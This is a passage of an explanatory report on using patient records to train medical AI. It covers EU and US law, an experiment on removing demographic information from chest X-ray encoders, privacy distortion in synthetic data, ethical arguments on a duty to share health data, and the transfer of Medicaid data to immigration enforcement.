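The new article also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and both providers and users of other AI systems. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model can now rely on the article to check the model for bias on its own patients, if that bias could affect their health or lead to discrimination. The extension does not require this check. The permission already applies, but the main duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. Until those duties start, a hospital that wants evidence from a supplier should ask for it in the contract.

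The deletion rule could make repeat audits difficult. A model that treats groups equally today may stop doing so when the hospital buys a new scanner, and checking it again requires the same field. A hospital that already records ethnicity for care can probably make a fresh copy for each check, but a developer that collected it only for the audit would have to collect it again.

The EU is also debating changes to the GDPR in a separate Digital Omnibus. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition and add wording on pseudonymisation. Their position would also let developers use sensitive data to train AI, subject to safeguards. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has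 agreed its own position, and in mid-November the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the changes as a proposal on its page *Digitaler Omnibus*. A hospital planning a dataset in December 2026 should follow the GDPR as it stands.

American law puts fewer obstacles in the way of measuring racial gaps, since de-identified records may include race, but it does little to require hospitals to measure them. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule that asks hospitals and insurers with federal funding to make reasonable efforts to find decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. An X-ray model takes only an image as input, so it does not clearly fall under that duty, even if it performs worse for Black patients. In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unequal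 effects that nobody intended.

### Erasing demographics from a chest X-ray model

Deleting the race field doesn't remove race from chest X-rays, because neural networks can often detect a patient's race in the images even though doctors can't. Askari and Golnari studied three encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of 512 or 768 numbers called an embedding. From the embeddings of RAD-DINO, an encoder made for radiology, a simple classifier could predict patients' sex almost perfectly (AUROC 1.00), their age group well (0.90) and their race fairly well (0.78).

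The researchers tested whether patients whose demographics are easy to read in this way are also easier to detect as members of the training set. They took 15,000 patients each from CheXpert and the chest X-ray dataset of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They left the encoders unchanged and trained only the head, the small final part that turns an embedding into diagnoses. For each setting, they trained 200 heads, each on a random half of 10,500 patients, and scored every patient's exposure to membership inference using Knolle and colleagues' method.

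On CheXpert, none of the 72 comparisons between readability and exposure gave a correlation stronger than 0.035. The researchers also found that the true correlation was unlikely to lie outside ±0.1 in any of the 72. In the NIH data, 22 of 28 comparisons met the same standard. The six exceptions all concerned age in the larger, fully trained heads, where patients whose age was easier to read were slightly less exposed.

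This doesn't contradict the finding that some groups have more than their share of highly exposed records. Askari and Golnari measured how clearly a patient's demographics showed in the embedding, not whether, for example, Black patients are more exposed than white patients.

They then used a method called LEACE to erase the information in the CheXpert embeddings that a linear classifier could use to predict age, race and sex. The table gives the results for heads that are small neural networks. Each gap is the difference between how often a model classified ill patients in a group as healthy and how often it did so among patients aged 60 to 80 or white patients.

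| | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success (AUC) | 0.698 | 0.700 | 0.907 | 0.913 |
| Gap, under 40 | 16.7 points | 5.4 points | 13.6 points | 10.1 points |
| Gap, 40 to 60 | 8.6 points | 3.5 points | 6.9 points | 5.1 points |
| Gap, Black patients | 9.5 points | 4.4 points | 10.6 points | 9.6 points |

Erasure did not improve privacy, but it narrowed the age gaps while lowering diagnostic AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02. The racial gap also shrank with BiomedCLIP, a more general medical encoder, though chance could explain that change. Erasure put patients aged 80 and over at a disadvantage. The BiomedCLIP heads had missed disease in this group 2.7 points less often than in patients aged 60 to 80, but after erasure they missed it 3.5 points more often. The NIH data showed a different pattern of gaps before erasure, so a hospital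 can't assume that erasure would help its own patients in the same way.

The erasure was also incomplete. A more flexible classifier could still predict sex from the RAD-DINO embeddings almost perfectly afterwards (0.994), so the experiment can't show what would happen if all demographic information were removed. The lack of any correlation in the original embeddings is therefore stronger evidence that demographics are not what exposes patients.

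The size of the head and the length of training mattered far more. These results are for RAD-DINO on CheXpert. One pass means going through the training data once.

| Head | Diagnostic AUROC | Attack AUC | Patients with a score of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.779 | 0.694 | 1.4% |
| Network with 8 units, 30 passes | 0.665 | 0.552 | 0% |
| Network with 64 units, 30 passes | 0.765 | 0.689 | 1.0% |
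| Network with 512 units, 5 passes | 0.770 | 0.694 | 2.9% |
| Network with 512 units, 30 passes | 0.770 | 0.907 | 59.3% |

Training the largest head for 30 passes instead of five exposed more than half of the patients without improving its diagnoses. The linear head and the five-pass network had the same overall attack AUC, but the network left twice as many patients highly exposed, so here too a single average would mislead a board. But on the NIH data with BiomedCLIP, shorter training slightly reduced diagnostic AUROC, from 0.762 to 0.741.

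Patients with many findings, rare findings or unusual images also tended to be more exposed, but most of the variation between patients remained unexplained. RAD-DINO's training data included CheXpert images, so its results on that dataset may be unrepresentative. The study covers only small heads on fixed encoders, and networks that a hospital trains end to end could behave differently.

On this evidence, a hospital that wants to protect its contributors should choose a simpler head or stop training earlier, and should not count removing demographic information as a privacy measure. It may still try erasure to make the model fairer, but it then needs to keep the demographic data, because LEACE uses each patient's recorded age, race and sex to find what to erase. The researchers needed the same data to see that the age gaps had narrowed. If the hospital deletes race from the dataset, it can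 no longer erase race from what the model uses or check whether doing so made the model fairer.

### Releasing synthetic records

To make synthetic data, a developer trains a generator on the real records and uses it to produce artificial ones. No artificial record belongs to a patient, which removes the most direct risk. But the generator, like other trained models, can memorise parts of the real records and reproduce them. Askari and Golnari cite earlier work which found that memorisation in medical generative models depends on how rare and distinctive a record is. Patients with unusual conditions may therefore get less protection than a board expects.

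Differential privacy limits this risk, but the noise can distort a small group badly. Take a simple generator that counts the patients in every combination of ethnic group, sex, age band and disease, adds noise to each count, and produces artificial patients in those proportions. A count can't be negative, so the program replaces negative results with zero. This pushes small counts upwards. With Laplace noise, the average result for a true count c is

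$$c+\frac{e^{-c\varepsilon}}{2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose a disease affects 10% of a group of 10,000 patients and 10% of a group of 200, and the ill and healthy patients in each group are spread evenly across 20 combinations of sex and age. Each combination then has 50 ill and 450 healthy patients from the larger group, but only one ill and nine healthy patients from the smaller group.

| Disease rate | Large group | Small group |
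|---|---|---|
| Real records | 10% | 10% |
| Synthetic, ε = 1 | 10% | 11.6% |
| Synthetic, ε = 0.1 | 10% | 33% |

At ε = 0.1, the small group's disease rate appears to be more than three times the real rate. The group also appears to have about 330 members instead of 200, so a board that checked only whether the group was well represented would find the inflated count reassuring.

Better generators avoid this distortion by estimating a few broad totals and filling in the rest from patterns across the whole dataset. A small group may then have the right size and overall disease rate, but symptoms copied from the majority. A model trained on such data would learn little about how the disease looks in that group. Producing 2,000 artificial patients from 200 real ones doesn't help either, because the extra records contain no new information.

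The most useful check is to train one model on the synthetic records and another on real records, then test both on real patients from each group. If performance differs more between groups with the model trained on synthetic records, the hospital can still release those records for teaching or for writing and testing software, with a warning against using them to train diagnostic models or measure fairness. This result would also help to show why synthetic data are not enough for a bias check under Article 4a.

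### Keeping the details and restricting access

A hospital can often leave the records intact and control who sees which part. With separate custody, the developer never receives the sensitive fields.

1. The hospital gives each patient a code and stores ethnicity in a separate file under that code.
2. The developer trains the model on the medical records and returns a prediction for each coded test patient.
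3. A small audit team at the hospital matches the predictions to the ethnicity file and calculates each group's error rates.
4. The team sends back the rates, after hiding any counts that are too small to release.

This lets the developer learn that the model misses too much disease in one group, but not correct the problem by giving that group's records more weight. The team could handle the weighting itself, either by supplying the weights or by running the training. Running the training is safer, because weights that differ by ethnicity reveal ethnicity.

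An outside auditor may be more believable than the hospital's own staff, especially if the hospital helped develop the model. But Article 4a doesn't allow any other party to receive or access the sensitive data. A hospital that relies on Article 4a can run the auditor's program on its own computers and share only the results. If the auditor needs to see the records, the hospital should look for another legal ground, such as patients' explicit consent.

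In a secure research environment, researchers log in to a protected system, analyse detailed records there, and take away only results that staff have checked. Under the European Health Data Space, approved users will work in such environments and may download only non-personal data. The dataset can keep detailed categories of age, place and ethnicity because outsiders never hold a copy, which makes these environments better for small groups than a heavily blurred file.

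These environments still depend on people following the rules, as the removal of UK Biobank's data showed. They also don't settle whether researchers have permission to use the records.

Trained models are also harder to check than tables. Staff can spot a count of 3 in a table, but they can't find the patients a model has memorised by reading its millions of parameters. A research environment should therefore require a patient-by-patient privacy audit before a model is exported, or keep the model inside and let outside users send it their cases.

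## Judging whether patients owe their data to research

Even if a secure research environment keeps records safe, there is still the question of whether a hospital needs patients' agreement to use them. *Do people have an ethical obligation to share their health information?* describes one view that taking part in research is praiseworthy but optional, and another that it is an obligation because everyone benefits when people take part. If patients have this obligation, a hospital has more reason to use their records without asking.

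### Easy rescue

In *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian start from a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer. If you walk past a shallow pond where a child is drowning, you ought to wade in, even though your clothes will get muddy. From this they derive a duty of easy rescue: when an action is a small burden to you and greatly benefits someone else, you ought to do it. The duty can also be collective. If everyone could post a few millilitres of blood in a vial, and this would end the blood shortage, each person ought to do so. Sharing medical records is similar, they argue, because it takes no effort and its main downside is a small added risk of a privacy breach.

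Porsdam Mann and colleagues estimate from American figures for 2009 to 2016 that healthcare providers exposed the records of about 0.02% of the population a year, compared with a 0.7% yearly chance of injury in traffic. This leaves out the companies that manage data for hospitals, which caused most of the breaches. Including them raises the estimate to about 0.3%, and by 2023 the yearly number of breached records was many times higher. Most of those records would have been at risk whether or not anyone used them for research, so the relevant risk is the one that research adds. Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how large it is, and breach statistics don't cover attacks on trained models.

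Ploug (2020), in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*, replies that this is no longer a duty of rescue, which is a duty to prevent harm. You must save a drowning child, but you needn't buy an inflatable unicorn for a child who is happily bathing, even if it is cheap and she would love it. Research often doesn't prevent harm, because it may only confirm what doctors already know or its results may never reach a clinic. Giving money or blood does so more reliably, so Ploug concludes that patients have at most an imperfect duty to help others, meaning that they may choose how.

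The objection that shared data may never help anyone is fair, though Porsdam Mann and colleagues answer that an organ donor card may never help anyone either, and that a small chance of a large benefit can still justify a tiny burden. The objection that patients could help in other ways is weaker, because a patient who shares her records can still give blood.

Ploug also argues that sharing data can harm patients even without a breach. He mentions a study of registry data which found that people with a body mass index between 30 and 40 cost society about €1,400 more a year in healthcare than the average person. Such a finding could add to prejudice against them. But that prejudice would affect people who withheld their records as much as those who shared them. It is therefore a reason for an ethics board to question the study, but only a weak reason for an individual patient to refuse to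 share data.

Müller (2022), *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development*, discusses the objection that sharing a record rescues nobody. A doctor rescues the patient later, perhaps with a tool that old records helped to train. The delay alone can't rule out a duty to share, since blood donors also give before the emergency. A more serious difficulty is that one record among 200,000 makes almost no difference to a model, whereas a unit of blood can save a particular patient. A post on downes.ca (2019) calls this the "data free-rider problem". The collective version of the duty is meant to solve it by considering everyone's contributions together. This works only if a patient can owe her share of a joint effort that would succeed without her, as many people believe about voting.

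### Fairness to earlier patients

*Consent and the ethical duty to participate in health data research* (Ballantyne and Schaefer, 2018) lists three possible grounds for a duty to take part in research: helping others, maintaining medical knowledge as a public good, and fairness. The argument from fairness is that patients today receive better care because earlier patients took part in research, so they should do the same for future patients. One patient representative interviewed for *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* expressed a similar view, saying that making herself available for research was the only way she could give something back.

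The usual objection is that many people have benefited little. Ballantyne and Schaefer reply that almost everyone in richer countries has benefited from vaccines and clean water, and that people must serve on juries even if the courts have done little for them. They add that patients who receive more care also generate more data, so contributions roughly match benefits. This is plausible where everyone has access to care, but less so for a patient whose record is long because she couldn't afford early treatment and ended up in an emergency department.

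Another objection is that patients already pay their share through taxes. Ballantyne and Schaefer answer that research needs both money and data about people. But Ploug points out that a health record, unlike money, reveals something about the patient. A government also can't take back a leaked diagnosis the way it can refund misused taxes.

There is also some doubt about what today's patients owe to earlier ones. Fairness normally requires people to share a burden that others have accepted, but many earlier patients never accepted one, because they didn't know that researchers were using their records. The argument for a debt to people who knowingly joined trials is stronger, but those people gave much more than a copy of their records.

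### Training a commercial model

Ballantyne and Schaefer limit their argument to data from public health services. They regard these data as a public resource because the data cover most citizens, can answer important questions about health, and cost public money to produce. For such data to be used without consent, they require at least that sponsors do not censor the results and that nobody patents or commercialises them. A hospital therefore can't use their argument to justify giving a company patients' scans for a product without asking the patients.

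These conditions are strict. Somebody has to certify a diagnostic model, maintain it and answer for its faults, and often that will be a company. The argument from easy rescue is more permissive, because a patient whose cancer is found early benefits whether or not the developer makes a profit. But the argument is weaker if hospitals can't afford the model, because fewer patients then benefit.

Müller would accept a duty only if a project met seven conditions:

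- The data are hard to re-identify.
- Security makes breaches improbable.
- The developers use no more data than they need.
- The model is unlikely to endanger people or discriminate against them.
- Every citizen has access to the model and to the knowledge gained from developing it.
- The developers are open about how they use the data and build the model.
- Nobody reuses the data for another purpose without consent.

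He believes that very few projects would qualify. A public health service could partly meet the access condition by offering a company's model free to every patient, but a company that kept its methods secret would still fail it. Participants in a workshop described in *Ethical and social implications of public–private partnerships* questioned whether anyone could in practice hold companies to serving the public, given their interest in profit. A hospital that relies on a duty to share should therefore write the public benefit into the contract before handing over any data.

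### Patients who face a larger risk

The duty of easy rescue doesn't require anyone to take a serious risk. Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept that some research carries more than minimal risk, for instance when it concerns rare diseases, mental health or reproduction. They argue that researchers should first try to reduce the risk, for example by keeping the data in a secure facility. If that isn't enough, researchers should ask for consent. If asking isn't practicable, they may go ahead only if the benefit greatly outweighs the likely harm.

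This procedure sorts projects by topic and type of data, but as Knolle and colleagues' audit showed, a model can expose individual patients even in a project that looks harmless. A hospital can't know which patients are exposed until someone has trained and audited a model. To argue that the risk is minimal, it should audit the model before releasing it and strengthen the protection if any patients are highly exposed.

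An argument based on the value of each contribution puts the most pressure on the smallest groups, because adding one record enlarges a group of 200 by 0.5% but a group of 10,000 by only 0.01%. Müller notes that some scholars call for a duty to ensure that datasets represent all groups, and that this would give underrepresented patients a particular duty to share. Yet some of these patients face a higher risk of exposure, which weakens the claim that sharing is an easy rescue for them. *Artificial intelligence needs better health systems to reduce inequalities* adds that communities with a history of harm from medical institutions may exercise a right not to be included.

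### When refusals bias the results

Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that asking for consent distorts research and so leads to avoidable deaths. In one of their examples, registrations at the Hamburg Cancer Registry fell by 70% after consent became a requirement, and research using the registry stopped.

Ploug replies that the possibility of bias can't create a duty to take part. At most, it is a reason to enforce a duty patients already have, and only if the bias is likely to occur and to harm them. He is right that a difference between patients who agree and those who refuse doesn't always distort a result. But his standard of proof is hard to meet, because the records that would reveal the bias are often missing. Where researchers could check, as with the American veterans due for a prostate biopsy, the difference was large enough to matter.

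Even a serious bias gives one patient little reason to share their records, because it comes from a pattern across thousands of decisions that a single refusal barely changes. The institution can change that pattern by asking in person, translating its forms or using an opt-out. Bias is therefore more useful for deciding which rule an institution should choose than for judging whether a patient who refuses has done wrong. Müller also points out that more records won't correct wrongly coded diagnoses or a developer's poor choice of training data, so a hospital should deal with those before it blames patients for a biased model.

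### Refusing to share and still using the results

*You Can't Have AI Both Ways* (Bak, Madai and colleagues, 2022) argues that it is unethical for governments to spend heavily on medical AI and also deny developers the data they need, because the money could have paid for care that is known to work. Germany, for example, promised €3 billion for AI between 2020 and 2025, while hospitals there usually allowed research only with consent or on fully anonymised data. The argument is about governments, although the title might suggest that patients who keep their records private shouldn't expect to benefit from AI.

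In Finland, a national authority gives researchers access to health data under detailed security rules, and the law allows national registries to include people without their consent. Bak and colleagues don't say that countries should relax their privacy rules, but they think a country that prefers strict privacy should spend less on AI. Since people disagree about how much privacy is worth, they want countries to decide through a fair and open process that includes patients, doctors and researchers.

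Their argument depends on privacy rules blocking useful research, which they don't always do. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, for example, were able to train their model on X-rays from past care at a German hospital. German law also had an exemption for research in the public interest, but institutions rarely used it, partly because they interpreted the law differently. In *Practices and Attitudes of Bavarian Stakeholders Regarding the Secondary Use*, some interviewees feared the exemption would become a "carte blanche" to use patient data. Clearer guidance might therefore free up more data than a new law would.

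The argument doesn't transfer easily to individual patients. A government can make its budget and privacy rules consistent because it controls both, while a patient controls neither and wastes almost nothing by refusing. If a hospital denied a diagnostic model to patients who refused to share their data, consent to sharing would hardly be free, and European law requires free consent. Patients with the best reasons to refuse would also receive worse care.

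Some writers regard refusal as selfishness or free riding, according to *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health*. The charge is fair against someone who expects to benefit, faces no more risk than others and can't be bothered, but not against someone who fears that her employer will learn of her HIV infection. A hospital can't tell from a form why a patient refused, and asking her would intrude further on her privacy. Even a patient who ought to have shared her data keeps her claim to treatment, as a smoker does. Contributors have a better case for setting conditions on sharing than hospitals have for making treatment depend on it. *Health data sovereignty* says that the widely accepted principle of benefit-sharing allows contributors to require access to the products of the research in return.

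### Autonomy

One argument for letting patients decide is that it respects their values. Ploug argues that people weigh the risks and benefits of research differently, and that an ethics committee can't know how each patient would weigh them. One patient may want to help any researcher who asks, while another may object to a project she thinks will stigmatise people like her.

Ballantyne and Schaefer answer that using a record doesn't touch a patient's body or change the course of her life, so overriding her wishes is less serious than forcing her into a drug trial. Their argument is convincing for most records as long as they stay protected. But disclosing a patient's abortion or psychiatric treatment may change her life a great deal.

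Refusing also protects patients less than they may expect. Porsdam Mann and colleagues point out that the record stays in the hospital's computers, where thieves can still reach it. Refusal keeps the record out of the trained model, but Bak and colleagues note that a model trained on people who agreed can still be used to draw conclusions about those who didn't. Consent is therefore mainly a way of giving patients a say, and an institution that relies on it still has to protect the data.

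### Confidentiality and honest disclosure

Patients tell doctors about drug use or sexual health because they expect the doctor to keep it private. If they stop expecting this, some will say less. Ploug cites studies in which 12% to 15% of patients had withheld information because of privacy concerns about health records. Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who favour using records without consent, report that about one patient in six protects their privacy by, for instance, avoiding care or giving false information. Those patients may receive the wrong treatment, and their records become less accurate for everyone who uses them.

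These figures concern worries about health records in general. They don't show that training a model makes patients less honest, and most patients may never hear about the training. Still, Ballantyne and Schaefer consider the loss of public trust the greatest obstacle to their proposal. They want legislators to introduce it after a public debate, research boards to publish the minutes of their decisions, and the public to have a searchable list of approved studies.

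Openness alone doesn't help a patient who reads the list and objects to what she finds. Unless she can opt out, she can keep a fact out of the dataset only by not telling her doctor. An opt-out lets her withhold her data from research and still be frank with her doctor, which is a good reason to keep it even if patients do have a duty to share and the opt-out introduces some bias.

### Privacy as fit with the setting

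The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described privacy in 2004 as "contextual integrity", meaning that information flows in ways that fit the setting in which someone gave it. On this view, a patient's diagnosis may properly pass from her family doctor to a surgeon, but not to her employer.

People may object to a use of their data that they didn't expect, even when nobody can identify them. A woman who has a mammogram expects a radiologist to look at it, and perhaps the hospital to use it for teaching, but she may not expect a company to train a product on it. *Ethical and social reflections on the proposed European Health Data Space* argues that patients are unlikely to have expected their records to train AI, and that uses beyond what people agreed to could damage trust in biobanks, which store samples and data for research.

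Patients' expectations are an imperfect guide, however. If they alone determined which uses were acceptable, hospitals could never introduce a new use, however valuable, or could make any use acceptable by announcing it often enough. A more helpful test is whether the new use serves the purpose for which patients gave the information. Using images from a screening programme to build a model that helps radiologists find cancer serves that purpose, while using them to help an insurer set premiums works against the interests of the women who were screened. A board can apply this test by writing down who would receive the data, for what purpose and on what conditions, and comparing this with what the hospital told patients when it collected the data.

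### Consent to unknown future uses

Broad consent seems to offer a compromise, but critics object that nobody can give informed consent to a project that doesn't exist yet. *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development* (Maris, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 publications and found concern that new applications of AI models may go beyond what patients could have anticipated.

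The objection holds if consent has to cover the use itself. But a patient can knowingly agree to let someone else decide, as people do when they appoint a trustee. She then needs to know who will approve projects, which uses are ruled out, whether companies can apply, and how to withdraw. *The ethics of data sharing and biobanking in health research* (Bull and Bhagwandin, 2020) reports on a meeting of 95 people from 35 countries, who agreed that broad consent can be appropriate for biobanks if the governance is trustworthy, participants are properly informed and involved, and the benefits are shared.

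Such consent lapses if the arrangement changes. A patient who agreed to university research under an independent committee hasn't agreed to let the data be sold to a company. The form should also explain that withdrawing may not affect a model that is already trained and published.

Meta consent, which Ploug favours, lets patients choose how much to delegate. A patient might give broad consent to public cancer research but ask to decide separately about each commercial project. Participants in workshops held by Maris and colleagues liked the idea of more control but worried that repeated requests would burden patients. A hospital could reduce the burden by asking about a few categories and letting patients change their answers later.

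### A duty to share and a licence to take

Even a patient who ought to share her data may have the right to refuse. Most people would agree that a rich person should give to charity, but a charity may not take money from his bank account without his consent. An institution that wants to use records without asking has to justify doing so, and the patient's duty to share is only part of that justification. Ballantyne and Schaefer accept that the duty doesn't on its own justify compulsory research, and they add that the intrusion is slight, the risk low and the research for the public good.

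A law can also permit the use of records on grounds other than a patient's duty to share them. *A user-driven consent platform for health data sharing in digital health applications* gives the example of Saxony in Germany, where doctors must report cancer cases to a registry. Patients can object, but an objection only restricts the use of data that directly identify them. The justification is the value of a complete registry, combined with limits on the data and who may see them.

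The table shows what the main positions imply. The last column is partly an inference, because most of these papers say little about opt-outs.

| Position | When may an institution use records without asking? | What follows for an opt-out? |
|---|---|---|
| Porsdam Mann and colleagues | When the risk is minimal, or when asking is impracticable and the benefit far outweighs the harm | Hard to justify at minimal risk, because it could also bias results |
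| Ballantyne and Schaefer | When public data serve the public good under strict safeguards | Not required |
| Ploug | Never | Acceptable only if patients know about it and can easily use it |
| Müller | In the few projects that meet all seven conditions | Less suitable than a system that lets patients ask questions and change their minds |
| Bak and colleagues | When a fair public process has decided so | Depends on the same process |

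More recent work has moved away from a general duty. Müller instead proposes a civic responsibility, under which citizens discuss which projects deserve support and may act responsibly by sharing data with one project and refusing another. Maris and colleagues describe his argument in their review, along with a related view that researchers should explain how they use data even where the law doesn't require consent. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need a new social contract for data in healthcare* (2019) had already suggested that if patients have obligations, institutions should also be obliged to look after the data. Under either approach, an institution that hides its plans or protects records badly has a weaker claim to patients' data.

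These arguments favour an opt-out that patients know about when a hospital trains a model for public benefit and an audit finds little risk. Opt-in is better if a company will control the results, if some patients remain highly exposed, or if the use differs from what patients were told. Using records without letting patients refuse needs a stronger reason, for example that a disease registry would fail if it were incomplete.

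### Compensation

If patients had a duty to share their data, a hospital wouldn't have to pay them for it, but those harmed would still be owed compensation. Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose a tax-funded, no-fault scheme. They think the public should compensate the unlucky few who are harmed, because everyone benefits from the research. A patient would have to prove that a privacy breach had harmed her, but not that anyone had been negligent.

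That proof may be impossible if the information came from a trained model, because attacks on models are hard to notice. A scheme for models would need an easier test. For example, it could accept a claim if an audit had found the patient highly exposed and someone had later used the same information against her.

A share of the profits is harder to justify. According to a post on the BMJ's blog site, patients have a weak claim to one, since the data exist mainly because they needed care. The post also says companies have no automatic right to publicly funded medical data. A public hospital can therefore refuse a company access, or ask for something in return on behalf of all its patients.

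## Judging who bears the risk and who gets the benefit

Patients as a whole can gain from data sharing even if one group or country bears most of the risk and another receives most of the benefit. In a 2022 paper subtitled "We should be sharing more, not less, data", Seastedt and colleagues argued that fairness calls for fewer limits on sharing.

### The case for sharing more

Their argument has three premises.

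1. People rarely re-identify patients in open health datasets.
2. Limiting these datasets slows medical AI, and patients everywhere pay for the delay with worse care.
3. Limits also make it harder to take part. Poorer countries can least afford this, so models will fit patients in rich countries even more closely than they do now.

They conclude that society should accept some risk of re-identification, because the risk can never be zero. But they also call for heavy penalties for anyone who re-identifies patients, and they regard patients' control over their data as a fundamental right.

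For the first premise, they searched more than 10,000 American publications over the five years to September 2021. They found 186 stories about re-identification. Of these, 23 described an actual case, and none of the 23 involved health data.

This is good evidence that public scandals were rare, but the search could not find attacks that nobody noticed. It also used only terms about re-identification, so it would have missed the misuse of records that already had names on them. A society that accepts a low average risk can also be exposing some patients to more risk than others. In the emergency dataset that Knolle and colleagues audited, for example, Medicaid patients had more than twice their share of the most exposed records.

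The second premise is plausible, since researchers have written thousands of papers using MIMIC, the Boston intensive care database. But MIMIC's users have to sign an agreement to get access, so its success supports sharing under conditions as much as it supports open data.

The third premise is the weakest. Seastedt and colleagues acknowledge that no data directly support it. They describe mostly practical obstacles. As many as 2.3 million Filipino families have no electricity, and clinics in sub-Saharan Africa struggle with unreliable internet and the cost of electronic records. Looser privacy rules would not remove these obstacles. Their proposal that richer countries should help pay for record systems is sound even if the premise is false.

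### What people in poorer countries ask for

Being included in a dataset doesn't guarantee any benefit from it. *What constitutes equitable data sharing in global health research?* (Evertsz, Bull and Pratt, 2023) reviewed 26 articles on how people in low- and middle-income countries view data sharing. Many of these people worried about too much sharing on bad terms. Funders and journals increasingly require researchers to share their data. Researchers in rich countries have more staff and computing power, so they can often publish results from the data before the people who collected it.

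Some people in the review favoured open access, but many thought it could do harm. They wanted authorship or equivalent credit, time to publish first, help with the cost of maintaining datasets, and the training and equipment to do their own analysis. For patients, they asked for research on local health problems, access to products such as vaccines, and results reported to the communities that supplied the data.

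When judging whether it is fair to expose patients to a risk, benefits to patients matter more than authorship, which helps the career of the scientist who shared their records but not the patients themselves. The review also drew on a narrow set of articles. Sixteen of the 26 came from institutions or projects linked to Wellcome, a British research funder, and 23 had at least one author at an institution in a rich country.

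The dispute over bird flu samples shows what can happen without agreed terms. *Advancing good governance in data sharing and biobanking* (Fernando, King and colleagues, 2019) describes Indonesia's complaint in 2007 that the World Health Organization had passed Indonesian samples to vaccine manufacturers without the country's consent. Indonesians could not afford the resulting vaccine. In 2011 the organisation's members agreed a framework under which manufacturers that receive flu samples make commitments in return, such as setting aside some of their vaccines.

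Sri Lanka's twin registry dealt with the problem earlier in the process. The country had no suitable laboratory for genetic analysis, so someone suggested that the registry send its biological samples abroad. Its managers instead spent five years building a laboratory, with help from Wellcome and foreign colleagues. The laboratory now analyses the samples, and the registry's institute trains researchers from across South Asia. This delayed the research, but it kept Sri Lankan scientists from becoming mere collectors of samples. Few institutions could do the same without outside money.

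These examples show a gap in the case for sharing more data. Seastedt and colleagues have an argument against a European privacy law that keeps a Ugandan hospital out of a joint dataset. Conditions that Uganda sets on the use of its own patients' data are different, because a country may be unwilling to share its data without them.

### Groups with more to lose

A model may miss more disease in one group because the training data contain few of its members. A hospital can try to correct this by asking them for more records. However, they may be scarce in the data because researchers or officials misused their information in the past, and disclosure may harm them more than it would harm other people. The hospital is then asking the patients it serves worst to take the greatest risk in return for a model that works as well for them as it already does for everyone else.

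Leaving a group out of the data also harms its members, through missed diagnoses. Whether this harm is greater than the harm from misuse of their data depends on how likely misuse is, and the group's own history is relevant evidence of that.

In the early 1990s, researchers from Arizona State University took blood from members of the Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon. Members understood the research to be about diabetes, which was common among them, although the consent form used broader wording. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the migration of the tribe's ancestors, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. The tribe barred the university's researchers from its land and sued. In 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and to return the remaining blood.

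Governments have misused data as well. In *Data invisibility in United States national healthcare datasets*, Al-Rousan, Banegas and colleagues (2026) recall that American officials used census data to help intern Japanese Americans during the Second World War. They argue that immigrants who avoid official data systems today are responding to what the government has actually done.

### Medicaid records and immigration enforcement

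The main recent example concerns Medicaid. Undocumented immigrants can't get full federal coverage, but some are in Medicaid's records because a state covers them or Medicaid paid for their emergency care. From at least 2013, the immigration enforcement agency ICE had a policy of not using these records to find people, and the government told patients so.

In June 2025 CMS, the agency that runs Medicaid, began giving patients' data to ICE. Judge Vince Chhabria wrote in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that ICE appeared to have access to all information about all Medicaid patients, including citizens. He temporarily blocked the use of data from the 20 states that had sued. Several laws seemed to permit such transfers, but he ruled on the narrow ground that the agencies had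 not considered the consequences of abandoning a promise that patients relied on.

In December 2025 the judge let ICE receive basic details, such as addresses, about immigrants without legal status in those states. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that in January CMS sent ICE a dataset on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally, and that ICE passed data to the analytics company Palantir. The judge paused the transfers in late May, but CMS then sent the same dataset again by mistake. ICE reported that it had deleted the file, but a wider search a day later found half a dozen users still had a copy from January. Palantir says the dataset has been purged.

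In September 2026 the judge ruled that ICE may not have the data of people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He told the two sides to work out an agreement to protect others who are in the country lawfully but temporarily.

The records already contained names and addresses, so nobody had to re-identify anyone, and adding noise to a trained model would have made no difference. The government's promise about how the records would be used failed to protect people because it was a policy, not a law, and the government could withdraw it.

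### Whether patients stayed away

KFF (2025), a health policy organisation, and The New York Times surveyed immigrant adults in autumn 2025. About half (51%) were worried that hospitals or health officials would share patients' information with immigration authorities. Among those who were probably undocumented, 78% were worried, and 48% said that they or a relative had avoided medical care since January because of immigration concerns. But among all the immigrants who had skipped or postponed care in the past year, more mentioned cost or lack of insurance (63%) than immigration status (19%).

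Hospital records also show a decline in emergency department visits. Salhi, Rapaport and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Emergency Department Visits Among Undocumented Patients*, counted visits at five Massachusetts hospitals during the 24 weeks before and after 21 January 2025. They could not tell who was undocumented, so they looked at patients with no recorded insurance or with a type of emergency coverage open to undocumented people. Visits by these patients fell by 11.2% among adults and 13.4% among children, while total visits hardly changed.

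The Medicaid transfer can't be the main cause of this decline, because it began only a few weeks before the study period ended. A more likely cause is the government's decision in January 2025 to drop its limits on immigration arrests at places such as hospitals. Some patients may also have left the area.

The number of undocumented people in California's Medicaid programme fell by 244,000, or 15%, between June 2025 and March 2026, according to the California Health Care Foundation (2026). The state stopped enrolling new undocumented adults in 2026, which probably explains part of the fall but doesn't directly explain the 20% fall among undocumented children. State officials mostly blame renewed eligibility checks, but two researchers told KFF Health News that the checks had fully resumed by mid-2024.

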